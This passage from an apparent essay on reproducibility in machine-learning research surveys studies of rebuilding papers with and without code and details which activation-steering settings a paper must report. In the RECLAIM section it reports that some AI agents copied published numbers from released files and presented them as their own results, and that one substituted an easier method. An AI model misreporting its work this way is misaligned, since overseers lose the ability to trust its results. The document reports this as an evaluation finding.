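*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) tests whether written descriptions are enough to reproduce a method. Between 2012 and 2017, Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers that each proposed a new method, without looking at the original code. He excluded any paper whose code he had seen before succeeding. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own program confirmed at least 75 per cent of its claims, and 162 papers (63.5 per cent) met this standard.

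This success rate is probably higher than most teams would achieve. Many of the methods were standard ones that others had already rebuilt and explained in lecture notes. Raff was also unusually persistent, and one paper took him four and a half years on and off. On the other hand, he made all the attempts alone and failed on every paper that needed a computing cluster.

He also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested whether they were linked to successful reproduction. Papers that reported their hyperparameters or had more tables were reproduced more often, while those with many equations per page were reproduced less often. Neither having an appendix nor releasing code (*p* = 0.213) made a clear difference. Because Raff refused to open the code, he could not have learned how much it would have helped him. He found only that authors who release code don't write noticeably better or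 worse descriptions than those who don't. This is mild evidence against the moral hazard that he and Farris later described, since careless descriptions should have made papers with code harder to rebuild. But as he notes, authors who share code may also care more about reproduction, which could offset any carelessness.

Raff emailed authors about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. He presumably wrote mostly when he was stuck, so these were probably harder papers, for which the text was almost never enough without the authors' help. That help may not explain the whole difference, because authors who answer questions may also write more clearly, and a reply can motivate the person asking. Still, he got no reply about nearly half of the papers, which counts against the idea that complaints would have forced a correction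 of word2vec.

Gundersen and colleagues compared how often AI papers could be reproduced with and without code. They took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016 and dropped eight that needed unavailable data or special hardware. They tried to reproduce the other 22 without contacting the authors, spending at most 40 hours on each. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers with code and data available (86 per cent) and five of the fifteen with only data available (33 per cent). They conclude that authors should share code and data by default and justify any exception.

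The gap is large, but the sample is very small. The exact 95 per cent intervals are about 42 to 100 per cent for the papers with code and 12 to 62 per cent for the others, and Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.06. "At least partly" is also a generous standard. One paper without code met this standard with a single matching result out of eight completed experiments, and one paper with code met it after the team had finished one of its ten experiments.

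The comparison also mixes two kinds of test, a problem that a larger sample would not fix. Gundersen and colleagues mostly reran the original code when they had it, but otherwise had to reimplement the method, which is a harder and more informative test. They ran out of time in ten of the fifteen cases without code. The 86 and 33 per cent figures are therefore best read as a measure of how much work missing code creates, which is evidently a lot.

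They also found that untidy or incomplete code hardly mattered as long as some code was there to read, whereas unclear data usually led to failure. They failed to reproduce any of the five papers where the dataset they found online did not match the description, or any of the four that did not explain how the data had been split. In a steering study the prompts serve as the data, so a company that shares its prompts but not its scripts may already have removed a large obstacle. I would give less weight to their finding that missing hyperparameters did no harm, because it rests on six papers and Raff found the opposite in a sample more than ten times as large.

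*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) applies these rates, 33 and 86 per cent, to a decade of AI papers. It estimates that the number of reproducible papers grew from about 305 in 2014 to about 7,265 in 2024, nearly 24-fold, while the field's output grew tenfold. Sharing has certainly increased, but the estimate assumes that rates from 22 famous papers, none later than 2016, hold for everything published since.

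### What AI agents can rebuild from text

AI agents make larger tests practical. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to replicate 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning without access to the authors' code. For each paper, the team worked with one of its authors to break the replication into small requirements, 8,316 in all, and scored each attempt by the weighted share it met. The best agent at the time averaged 21.0 per cent. On three of the papers, people who had or were working towards machine-learning doctorates scored 41.4 per cent after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, compared with 26.6 per cent for an agent. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the agents' scores are mainly of historical interest.

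The human score is less dated. Skilled people with two days and no code met well under half of the requirements, even with clarifications from the original authors. Starace and colleagues had to add a sheet of these clarifications to each of the 20 papers, although the conference had selected these papers for special presentation. Some of the notes only declare parts of a paper out of scope, so a sheet doesn't prove that the text had gaps, but it does suggest that good authors routinely leave out things that others need. One of the 20 was an interpretability paper, on how training makes a language model less toxic.

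*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) is the cleanest test of whether a written description can replace code, though it covers social science. The study used 48 economics and political-science papers whose code other researchers had already rerun successfully, so an unreproducible result could not explain an AI agent's failure. The agents received the original data, a description of the methods that a language model had extracted from the paper, and the paper's tables with the numbers blanked out. They had to write their own programs to fill in the tables.

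Written descriptions preserved the direction of results fairly well. For the three best agents, 85 to 91 per cent of the reproduced coefficients had the same sign as the original, compared with 68 per cent for always guessing "positive". For the best agent, more than 80 per cent of the reproduced coefficients were within 1.96 original standard errors of the original values. These figures exclude coefficients that the agents failed to produce, so they somewhat overstate the agents' performance. Written descriptions were much worse at preserving exact values. Even the most successful agents earned the top grade, which requires numbers within about 2 per cent of the originals, on only about a fifth of the papers.

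Kohler and colleagues also had a language model trace each discrepancy to a cause. It attributed the largest share to papers whose text omitted or contradicted something in the code. The shares are rough, because human checkers confirmed only 33 of 49 such attributions and were unsure about ten more. One paper analysed party membership without explaining how the dataset coded it. An agent that assumed the value for Democrats was 100 got a worse match than one that correctly assumed 200. Better agents seemed to be less affected by such gaps because they guessed right more often, so whether a description is sufficient depends partly on who is reading it. A specialist in steering might likewise guess the right token position where a newcomer would not.

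### RECLAIM: the same agents on papers with and without code

Neither study let agents use the authors' code for any paper, so neither can show how much it would have helped. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) tried to measure this by testing four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, grouped by what their authors had released. For 34 papers, the code, data and trained weights were all public. For 33, the weights were missing, so the agent had to train the model with the authors' code. For the other 33, the data were public but the code was not.

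Before any agent started, the team fixed one number for each paper as the target, taken from the experiment that needed the least compute while still supporting the paper's central claim. One paper proposes a way of adapting image-recognition models, and its target was an accuracy of 79.42 per cent on a set of satellite images. A result counted if it fell within the authors' tolerance or, if they gave none, within 5 per cent of the published value. For about a third of the papers, the agent had to beat a baseline or pass a threshold instead. The team gave each agent the paper, whatever the authors had released, the target value and up to 96 hours on an H100, a powerful graphics processor. The agent had to work out from the paper which settings produced the target value.

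Agents that know the answer may copy it, so Salunkhe and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, read the logs instead of relying on the agents' reports. It traced each number to the command that had produced it and gave zero to any run that had copied a number. Three people graded the same runs without seeing the model's verdicts. Their agreement with the model on which runs had succeeded gave an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. This is good enough to compare groups of papers, but not to trust every verdict.

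| Agent | Code, data and weights (34 papers) | Code but no weights (33 papers) | No code (33 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 (41%) | 9 (27%) | 4 (12%) |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 (26%) | 9 (27%) | 5 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 (15%) | 6 (18%) | 2 (6%) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 (9%) | 5 (15%) | 2 (6%) |
| All four | 31 of 136 runs (23%) | 29 of 132 runs (22%) | 13 of 132 runs (10%) |

The headline figures of 41, 27 and 15 per cent are the best in each column and come from two different agents. The bottom row is more informative because it covers all four agents. Missing weights made almost no difference to the success rate, but the rate was less than half as high when code was missing, and every agent did worst in that condition.

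These failures don't show that the text of the papers was insufficient. Salunkhe and colleagues had a language model sort the runs by what had gone wrong. Of the 132 runs without code, 38 failed mainly because the agent wrote its own version of the method and never checked it against the numbers in the paper. In another 24 the agent ran the wrong experiment, and in ten it never ran one. Together these make up more than half of the runs. For one paper, an interpretability study of how much of a model's circuits different methods recover, the agent tested a method other than the paper's, noting that it was "the cleanest to implement". More detail in the paper would not have prevented that.

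Other cases are harder to judge. When an agent tried to reproduce a paper on image recognition, its baseline reached 54.2 per cent accuracy, where the paper reported 61.4. The agent carried on and ended up at 40.8 per cent, against a target of 65.9. It should have stopped at the first mismatch, but that mismatch could have come from a bug or from a setting the paper leaves out. Salunkhe and colleagues did not have people reproduce any of the papers, so nobody knows how many of the failures a competent human could have avoided.

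They also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money, and ran each agent only once per paper. Stronger models would very likely do better in all three columns, but it is less clear whether the gap between the columns would shrink. Without code, the most common failure was that agents didn't check their own work. This failure was much rarer in the two stronger agents than in the two weaker ones, which suggests that the gap would narrow. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the four overall, had the widest gap.

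Papers with and without code could also differ in other ways. Those without code needed far more computing, about 630 hours in total compared with 143 for the papers with everything released, and the agents succeeded in only one of 48 runs on the 12 papers that needed the most. This explains only part of the gap, because without those 12 the success rate is still 12 or 13 per cent for papers with no code and 23 to 25 per cent for the other two groups. Some papers without code also lacked weights, which meant more work for the agent. The agents may have seen some of the released code during training, which would inflate the results for papers that had any. And if these authors resemble those in natural language processing, the ones who withheld code were more likely to leave out other details too.

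A better experiment would give the same papers to two groups of agents and hide the code from one group. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the AutoExperiment benchmark does something similar on a small scale by deleting up to five functions from the working code of four papers. Until someone hides all of the code for a large set of papers, the best available estimate, though a rough one, is that missing code halves an agent's success rate.

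RECLAIM also partly supports Raff and Farris. With everything released, even the best agent failed on most papers. In 18 of the 136 runs in that group, the agent measured the wrong released model or dataset, and for seven papers in the benchmark, a released file stated a different setting from the paper. Some agents found the published number in a file that came with the code and reported it as their own result, which can't happen if there is no code. In successful runs that required rebuilding a method, the agent usually checked each rebuilt part against a number in the paper before going further. Intermediate results in a paper therefore help anyone working without the code.

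### Judging interpretability papers without running the code

No comparable experiment exists for steering. In the closest work, Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, an AI evaluator for interpretability research. It reads a study's report, runs its code, tries to replicate the results and tests whether they carry over to new models or data. The team used it on 30 pieces of research, 20 by AI agents and ten by people. Human experts filled in the same yes-or-no checklists, and the evaluator's answers matched theirs more than 80 per cent of the time. It found 67 of the 87 problems that the experts had found, along with 51 that they had missed.

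Bai and colleagues then tested two versions of the evaluator with less access. One saw only the final report, and the other could read the code but not run it. Agreement with the experts fell to about 45 per cent on average. This suggests that judging an interpretability paper by reading it, as most reviewers do, may be unreliable. In one well-known project on removing concepts from language models, for example, the evaluator found that the public code lacked the scripts for two of the paper's experiments, which a reader could not have learned from the paper alone.

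The drop to 45 per cent supports the claim that reading about an interpretability experiment is a poor way to find out whether it was done properly, but it doesn't measure how well text can replace code. The main reason is that nobody in this comparison tried to rebuild a study from its report alone. Several checklist questions also concern the code itself, such as whether it runs, and an evaluator without code can't answer those. The restricted versions tended to mark items as failed when in doubt, which lowers agreement even if the research is sound. The experts were three of the paper's own authors, with only one assigned to each study.

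Steering vectors may well be easier to reproduce from a written description than the success rates above suggest. Raff found that papers were easier to reproduce when the method took fewer lines of code, and a steering vector takes very few. A feature dictionary requires a separate training run, so it is more like the papers the agents struggled with.

If the model is private, outsiders with the published scripts would be in roughly the same position as the evaluator when it could read the code but not run it. They could not confirm the result by reading the scripts, but they would not have to guess at missing details as the agents did with the party codes.

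## What must a paper say about how the model was steered?

A steering intervention can be written in one line, but carrying it out requires about a dozen decisions. Abdullaev and colleagues answered "Yes" to the NeurIPS question on reproducibility and explained that their paper specifies the models, datasets, baselines, metrics, layers, "steering settings" and search procedure. The list is sensible, but most of those decisions fall under "steering settings".

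### The formula

With the layer *ℓ* and the token *t* spelled out, adding a vector *v* at strength *λ* to the residual stream *h* looks like this:

*h*(*ℓ*, *t*) → *h*(*ℓ*, *t*) + *λv*

Setting a dictionary feature with direction *d* and natural activation *f*(*t*) to a chosen value *c* looks like this:

*h*(*ℓ*, *t*) → *h*(*ℓ*, *t*) + (*c* − *f*(*t*))*d*

Some methods overwrite the stream instead of adding to it. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), which tested steering methods on up to 36 open models, covers both cases with the formula *αh* + *λv*. Setting *α* = 1 adds the vector to the stream, and setting *α* = 0 replaces the stream with the vector. If a paper mentions only "patching in" a vector, readers can't tell which operation was used.

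### Loading the model

A paper should say whether it steered a base model, which only continues text, or an instruct version, which its developer has trained further to answer users. "Llama 3.1 8B" can refer to either. Da Silva and colleagues tested two methods, function vectors and task vectors, that compress a task, such as giving the antonym of a word, into a vector that should make the model do the task without seeing any examples. Function vectors worked better on average in the further-trained models, while task vectors worked worse. A paper should also give the model's exact revision, because developers sometimes replace a model's files without changing its name.

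A paper must also report the software versions it used. Da Silva and colleagues built on the original implementation of task vectors, but did not replicate them on Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 because the Hugging Face library, the usual software for running open models, had changed how it handled caching and tokenisation between versions.

Numerical precision matters less. Many open models run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which can only represent multiples of 0.5 between 64 and 128. If one number in the residual stream is 100 and the steering vector adds 0.2, the result rounds back to 100, whereas 32-bit arithmetic would give 100.2. Most numbers in the stream are far smaller, so precision will rarely determine whether an effect exists. But it can easily change a word, after which the output diverges from the original, so a team trying to reproduce the exact text needs to know the format.

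### Chat template and start token

Chat models expect input in a chat template, whose special tokens mark where the user's message begins and ends and where the assistant's answer starts. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out that the number of these tokens differs between models, which can change the best position for reading activations. The template also makes "the last prompt token" ambiguous. One team may take it to be the question mark at the end of the user's message, and another the last template token before the answer, several positions later.

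Leaving out the template changes the model's behaviour. According to *As a Language Model* (2026), the template makes models more likely to describe themselves with disclaimers and less likely to describe themselves as having experiences. Adding a fixed vector to the activations of an instruct model without a template reproduced the effect on disclaimers. For this behaviour at least, a team that forgets the template is therefore in effect starting from an already steered model.

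Outsiders can't reliably guess what the original team did. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the baseline accuracies of an earlier study. That study's code applied the template to three of its models but not to a fourth. Someone working without the code would probably have treated all the models alike. On a sample of 200 mathematics questions, applying the template lowered accuracy for all six models in the new study, usually by a lot.

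The input to many models should also begin with a special start token. Some scripts add it twice, once with the template and once when they convert the text to tokens, and others omit it. The start token often has far larger activations than ordinary tokens, so it can distort an average that includes it.

### Which text, and which token

Next, the team runs the model on some texts and records activations. Ye and colleagues varied only this step. To make a model use emojis, for example, they took activations from an instruction to use emojis followed by a question, from the same text with an emoji-filled answer, or from the answer alone. In each case they either read the last token or averaged over all tokens. The average success rates for three open models were:

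| Text that supplied the activations | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer alone | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Reading the last token works better when the text stops before the answer than when it includes the answer. If a paper reports only the texts or only the token position, a second team could therefore get either of two quite different results. Ye and colleagues suggest that the useful signal occurs just before the model produces the behaviour. They tested this on 16 word tasks, such as antonyms, where the model's work is largely done once the answer has appeared. Activations from just before the answer gave far better vectors than averages over texts that contained it.

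These rates come from the best layer and strength for each condition, so they overstate how well all six work. But when the team chose the settings on one set of questions and tested them on another, the last token of the instruction and question still did better than the average over the answer.

Even a team that knows which token it wants can read the wrong one. Singh and Chaudhary (2026) report in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* that reading at a fixed position often picked up padding or end-of-text tokens.

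The wording of the prompts also changes the vector, though it is less clear how much this matters for behaviour. Braun and colleagues varied whether their prompts included the answer, an instruction and five worked examples, and got very different vectors that steered about equally well. This appears to contradict Ye and colleagues, which may be explained by differences in what the two teams measured. Braun and colleagues always read a single token and measured how far steering shifted one model's preference between two given answers. Ye and colleagues also tried averaging over tokens, and they required readable free text that showed the behaviour. A vector that can shift a choice between two answers may well be too crude to produce fluent text.

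Similar average performance can also hide differences between kinds of test. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) built vectors for character traits from descriptions, dialogues and narration, and the cosine similarities between them were below 0.5. In the open model Apertus-8B, the dialogue vectors had an average effect of 18.6 on dialogue prompts and 5.3 on narration. The effects varied widely from prompt to prompt, so the exact figures mean little. But someone who built the vector from one format and tested it on another could easily conclude that it hardly worked.

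A paper should also give the number of prompts. Braun and colleagues found that with 5 to 30 randomly chosen samples, the vectors for a single prompt type varied too widely to distinguish one prompt type from another. With 200 to 500 samples, the vectors from different draws had cosine similarities above 0.99. So a team that used ten prompts needs to print them all, while a team that used hundreds could describe how it wrote them and print some examples, as long as others can write similar ones.

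A paper that must keep its prompts private could still usefully report the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two sets of activations. The higher this ratio, the more cleanly the sets separate. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) computed it for 38 datasets. In each of six open models, its correlation with how well the vector steered was between 0.69 and 0.82. A second team with the same model could compare its own ratio with the published one before running any tests, and a much lower value would suggest a problem with its prompts. The evidence is only correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions, so a good ratio would not prove that the vector is right.

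### How to average

Suppose a team averages over all tokens and has two prompts, one with 10 tokens and the other with 90. Along the direction of interest, the short prompt shifts the activations by 1 on average and the long prompt by 0. The team can average within each prompt and then across prompts, or it can pool all 100 tokens:

by prompt: (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5

by token: (10 × 1 + 90 × 0) / 100 = 0.1

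The phrase "we averaged the activations" could describe either procedure, but the first gives a vector five times as long. Strength 4 with the first vector therefore moves the model as far along this direction as strength 20 with the second. In a real model, the two prompts would also shift the activations in different directions, so the choice of procedure would change the vector's direction as well as its length.

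In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) make this step clear by giving the formula for averaging by prompt and explaining that they chose it so that long prompts do not dominate. Reading one token per prompt avoids the problem because every prompt then counts equally.

Averaging over tokens also brings back the start token. In most language models, each token can only draw on the tokens before it, so the start token has the same activations in every prompt. These cancel when the team subtracts one set of prompts from the other if the prompts are equally long. But suppose the start token's activations have length 1,000, the flattery prompts have 10 tokens each and the candour prompts have 12. The start token then contributes 1,000/10 = 100 to one average and 1,000/12 ≈ 83 to the other, which leaves the steering vector with a component of length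 about 17 that has nothing to do with flattery. Authors who average over tokens should therefore say whether they left out the start token.

### What to subtract

The average activation over emoji prompts reflects the chat format, the question and the fact that the model is about to answer, as well as emojis, so the team has to subtract something to remove these other influences. Ye and colleagues measured the size of the problem by removing the instruction and examples from a prompt while keeping the final question and the start of the answer. The activations for the full and shortened prompts had average cosine similarities of 0.77 in Gemma, 0.55 in Llama and 0.82 in Qwen, so much of the content of the recorded activations had little to do with the target behaviour.

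They then built vectors by simple averaging in three ways. In Gemma, the success rate was 0.29 when they subtracted nothing, 0.60 when they subtracted contrasting prompts, and 0.86 when they subtracted the matching shortened prompts. The rates for Llama were 0.17, 0.35 and 0.55. These differences are larger than those in the table above, and many authors would describe all three vectors as the average activation for the behaviour.

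Fonseca Rivera and Africa print all 152 neutral words they used as a baseline, so readers can see that "glass" and "bag" each appear twice and count double. This makes almost no difference among 152 words but would matter in a list of five. They built each concept's activation from the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, but it isn't clear whether they put the neutral words into the same prompt. If they used the bare words, the vectors also include the effect of "Tell me about" on the model.

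### Whether to rescale the vector

Suppose a paper reports strength 2. The raw steering vector has length 5, and the residual stream at that layer has length 100. The size of the push depends on whether the team rescaled the vector to length 1 before multiplying:

raw vector: 2 × 5 = 10, or 10 per cent of the stream

rescaled vector: 2 × 1 = 2, or 2 per cent of the stream

Both conventions are reasonable, and each appears in good papers. Fonseca Rivera and Africa deliberately left their vectors at their natural lengths, while Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) rescaled theirs to length 1 in *SteerCheck*. As with the two update formulas of Abdullaev and colleagues, a team that tries to reproduce the work using the wrong convention will get the size of the push wrong, in this case by a factor of five.

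Authors can prevent this by reporting the length of the vector and the typical length of the stream at the steered layer, along with the strength. Readers need the stream's length because it usually grows from layer to layer, so a push that is large early in the model can be small near the end. Da Silva and colleagues noticed that function vectors can be short compared with the stream, and tried strengths from 0.5 to 64 rather than only the usual 1.

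Even two pushes of equal length can affect a model very differently. Luo and colleagues therefore measure the dose by its effect on text unrelated to the behaviour. They compare the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering on neutral prompts, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For a small push of strength *c* along *v*, this is approximately:

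KL ≈ ½ *c*² *v*ᵀ*Fv*

The matrix *F* describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to a push in each direction. Two vectors of the same length can have very different values of *v*ᵀ*Fv*, so Luo and colleagues adjust the strength for each vector until the divergence is between 0.09 and 0.11. The result depends on the neutral prompts and the number of tokens counted, 16 in their case, so a paper should report both. The measure suits private models because a company can publish the divergence and the neutral prompts without revealing the vector, and a team with another model can aim for the same divergence.

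### Which layer, and where in it

"Layer 13" can mean two different places in the same model. Programmers often count from zero, which makes layer 13 the fourteenth layer. The Hugging Face library's list of recorded activations starts with the input to the first layer, so item 13, also counting from zero, is the output of the thirteenth layer. A team that builds its steering vector from item 13 and adds it to the output of the model's layer 13 unknowingly applies it one layer later than where it was built.

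Researchers can also add a vector at several points within a layer. A typical layer first moves information between tokens through attention, then processes each token separately, adding the result of each step to the residual stream. A vector added before the attention step can affect what information other tokens receive in that layer, while one added at the end cannot do so until the next layer. Some papers add the vector at several layers. The effects accumulate, so these papers should list every layer.

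An error of one layer may be harmless if steering works across a broad range of layers, but it doesn't always. In the tests by Da Silva and colleagues, task vectors often worked well at their best layer but poorly on average across layers, which suggests that they depend heavily on the choice of layer. The best layers also varied widely between models and tasks. Fonseca Rivera and Africa give both the layer and the total, such as 28 of 42, which at least lets a team with a different model aim for the same relative depth. Adding "counting from zero, at the layer's output" would specify exactly where they steered.

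### Which tokens to steer

The formula contains a token index *t*, and many papers never specify which values it takes. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) describes steering all generated tokens as common. Luo and colleagues steer only the tokens after the prompt, Fonseca Rivera and Africa steer only the last prompt token, and Cao and colleagues steer the whole prompt and a fixed number of answer tokens.

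The effect of a given steering strength depends heavily on which tokens are steered. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used maximum strengths of 3 to 5 when steering all tokens or all prompt tokens, and 50 to 80 when steering only the last prompt token or only the output. A second team that took a strength of 60 from the paper and applied it to every token would be using at least twelve times the maximum that Gao and colleagues used in that set-up.

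If the team steers only generated tokens, the first token of the answer is unsteered, because the model predicts it from the last prompt token. This hardly matters in a long answer, but if the test is a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer, the intervention cannot change the result.

To avoid processing the whole text again for every new token, the software caches two vectors per layer for each past token, called keys and values, which attention uses when the model processes later tokens. When the team steers a token, this also changes the keys and values stored for it in later layers, which can then affect every subsequent token. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes how this effect compounds when the model is steered at every step, and proposes avoiding this by changing the stored vectors once, after the prompt.

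Whether the cache is on can therefore change what a script does. Suppose the script adds the vector to "the last token" each time the model runs. With the cache on, the model processes only the newest token at each step, so when it predicts the hundredth word, it uses stored keys and values that reflect steering at the last prompt token and all 99 words generated since. With the cache off, the model processes the entire text again at each step, and the script steers only the token that is last at that step, leaving all the earlier ones unsteered. Steering is much weaker with the cache off, although the intervention code is the same and most people think the cache affects only speed. A paper can avoid the problem by stating which tokens carry the vector when the model predicts a given word.

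### Steering with a dictionary

A dictionary feature's number is useless without the exact dictionary, because a new training run may not find the same features or put them in the same order. The paper therefore has to identify the training run, the dictionary's size and the layer it belongs to. It should also specify which part of the model the dictionary reconstructs. A sparse autoencoder usually reconstructs the residual stream itself, whereas a transcoder approximates one of the steps that add to the stream, so its features act at a different point.

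Like the strength of a raw vector, the chosen value *c* is only meaningful relative to the length of the feature's direction *d*. Doubling the length of *d* and halving all the feature's activations leaves the dictionary's reconstruction unchanged, but a value of 10 then pushes twice as far. Authors should therefore give the length of *d* or publish *d* itself. If they express *c* as a multiple of the feature's maximum activation, they should also report that maximum.

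The paper should also say whether the team set the feature to a value or multiplied it. Where the feature is inactive, *f* is zero, so setting it to 10 adds 10*d*, but multiplying it by 10 adds nothing. Multiplying therefore strengthens a concept only where it already appears, while setting the value introduces the concept everywhere. A team might describe either method as turning the feature up tenfold. If the team changed several features at once, it should list them all with their values, since both the strength and the choice of features mattered when outsiders rebuilt Anthropic's rhyme-planning experiment, discussed in a later section.

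### How the team found its settings

With these details, the second team could apply the vector exactly as the first team did. It still needs to know how the first team chose the layer and strength, especially if it has to use another model and search for a suitable layer and strength there.

Da Silva and colleagues show how much results depend on the search for steering settings. They compared function vectors with a prompt that contained five worked examples. The vectors reached at least 90 per cent of the prompt's accuracy in 20 per cent of the combinations of model and task when the researchers used the best layer for each model and the default strength and numbers of attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens). That share rose to 52 per cent when they also searched over eight strengths and eight numbers of heads. The original study had found that the benefit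 levelled off after about ten heads in one model, GPT-J, but Mistral 7B needed 128 heads before the vector worked at all for the task of naming a country's capital.

A second team that copied the published defaults to a new model would thus have failed in many cases where a search would have succeeded. A paper should therefore report the range it searched, and the second team should do a comparable search before declaring a failure. The 52 per cent figure is somewhat inflated by luck, because the search covers up to 2,048 settings in a model with 32 layers, and Da Silva and colleagues kept the best score on the same 50 word pairs. Their main conclusion still holds, since nearly half of the combinations fell short even with this advantage.

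Papers commonly search many settings and report the best result. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tried eight strengths at each layer, then further values around the best one, and reported the highest accuracy. It discloses this and lists the eight strengths, but the list omits the further values, so readers can't work out how many settings it tried. Stating the total would fix that. Reporting the result for every layer and strength is better, and usually takes only one small table or plot. Readers can then see whether the effect covers a broad range of settings or appears at only one, and a second team that finds no effect can check whether its settings were just outside that range.

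Luo and colleagues go further by setting the steering strength on neutral prompts, without looking at the behaviour they want to change. So they can't have picked the strength that gave the most impressive result, and anyone with the neutral prompts and the target divergence can repeat the choice. This takes more work than picking the best score, and the effect will often be smaller.

### A specification for the flattery study

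The table below specifies the intervention in the imaginary flattery study, with invented values for details that the example has not needed so far.

| Choice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and software | Instruct version with its revision number; bfloat16; library versions |
| Template and start token | The developer's own template, one start token |
| Extraction prompts | 200 pairs, printed in an appendix |
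| Token read | Last template token before the answer |
| Averaging | One token per prompt, all prompts weighted equally |
| Baseline | Average for the 200 candour prompts |
| Scale | Not rescaled; vector length 5, average stream length 100 |
| Strength | 4, so each push is 20 per cent of the stream's length |
| Layer | Output of the sixteenth of 32 layers, counting from one |
| Tokens steered | Last prompt token and every generated token, with caching on |
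| Search | 32 layers × 5 strengths, chosen on 100 separate questions; all 160 results in an appendix |

Apart from the prompts and the search results, this information takes up less than a page. A company that withholds its code, model and vector could still fill in nearly every row. It might object to reporting the total number of layers, which hints at the model's size, but it could give the relative depth instead.

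## What must a paper say about how the effect was measured?

A second team could follow that specification exactly and still be unable to check the 61 per cent. If it gets 45 per cent, it may have asked harder questions, let the model write longer answers, or used a judge model with a stricter definition of flattery. Details about layers and vectors won't show which of these explains the difference, so a paper must describe the measurement as fully as the intervention.

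### Probabilities, choices and free text

Researchers can measure steering by the probability of a particular token, by the model's choice between given answers, or by the text it writes freely, and the same experiment can look very different depending on which they use. Suppose steering raises the probability that the next word is "genius" from one in ten million to one in a hundred thousand. That hundredfold increase looks enormous on a logarithmic plot, but there is still only about a 0.3% chance that "genius" would appear in that position even once in 300 answers. A paper that reports a ratio or a change in log-probability should therefore also give the probabilities before and after steering.

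Luo and colleagues found a milder case. On 1,024 questions about factual claims, steering the open model Qwen3-14B multiplied the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.4 but did not measurably increase the number of questions the model answered correctly.

Multiple-choice tests take little compute and need no judge, but success on them may not carry over to free text, as Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*. Raj (2026) tested this on four open models in *How Far Can You Steer?*. He used multiple-choice results to choose the steering layers and strengths, then had the models answer 24 open-ended questions for each behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A judge model scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4.

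| Behaviour | Steered against it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Raj's steering changed only sycophancy as intended in both directions. Models hallucinated slightly more whether they were steered toward hallucination or away from it. The test is small and nobody compared the judge's scores with human ones, but a paper that claims to control hallucination based only on multiple-choice results needs to say that it has no other evidence.

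### The test questions and the sampling

A narrow set of test questions can make a steering vector look better than it is. Luo and colleagues tested vectors meant to stop models from agreeing with users' mistakes. They wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with a mistaken user and one with a user who is right, and tested two models with two scoring methods. Steering raised the correct answer's score in all four cases when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of the four when the user was right. The vectors seem to have made the models contradict users in general, which would have looked like a gain in truthfulness if every test user had been mistaken. Authors should print their test questions, or at least describe every kind they asked and every kind they left out.

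A paper also needs to report the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable words. At temperature zero, also called greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable one. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used greedy decoding so that only the steering could change the text. This makes comparisons cleaner, but the rates are not interchangeable with those from sampled text. A phrase that appears in a fifth of sampled answers to a question may appear in every greedy answer or in none.

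Sampling each question several times measures the model's behaviour on that question more precisely, but it adds less information than asking the same number of different questions. Suppose the flattery team had asked 30 questions ten times each instead of 300 different ones. If the model tends to answer each question the same way every time, the team has closer to 30 independent results than 300, and the standard error on 61 per cent is nearly 9 percentage points instead of 3. A paper should report the number of questions and the number of samples per question separately.

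A paper must also report its limit on answer length and any answers it excluded for reaching that limit, so that readers can allow for the exclusions. Raj compared answers in sets of three, one unsteered and one steered in each direction. He reports dropping 12 of 288 sets because an answer had not ended after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from one model, Llama 3.1, under two kinds of steering. Excluding them was reasonable, since the judge could not grade an unfinished answer, but it removed some of the cases where steering had done the most damage.

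### How far apart can two rates be?

Many steering experiments use few trials, and two teams can then get quite different rates without disagreeing. Suppose the first team sees the behaviour in 10 of 50 trials. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for samples of this size, because the usual formula tends to give intervals that are too narrow. With an observed rate *p*, *n* trials and *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the Wilson interval is:

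[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

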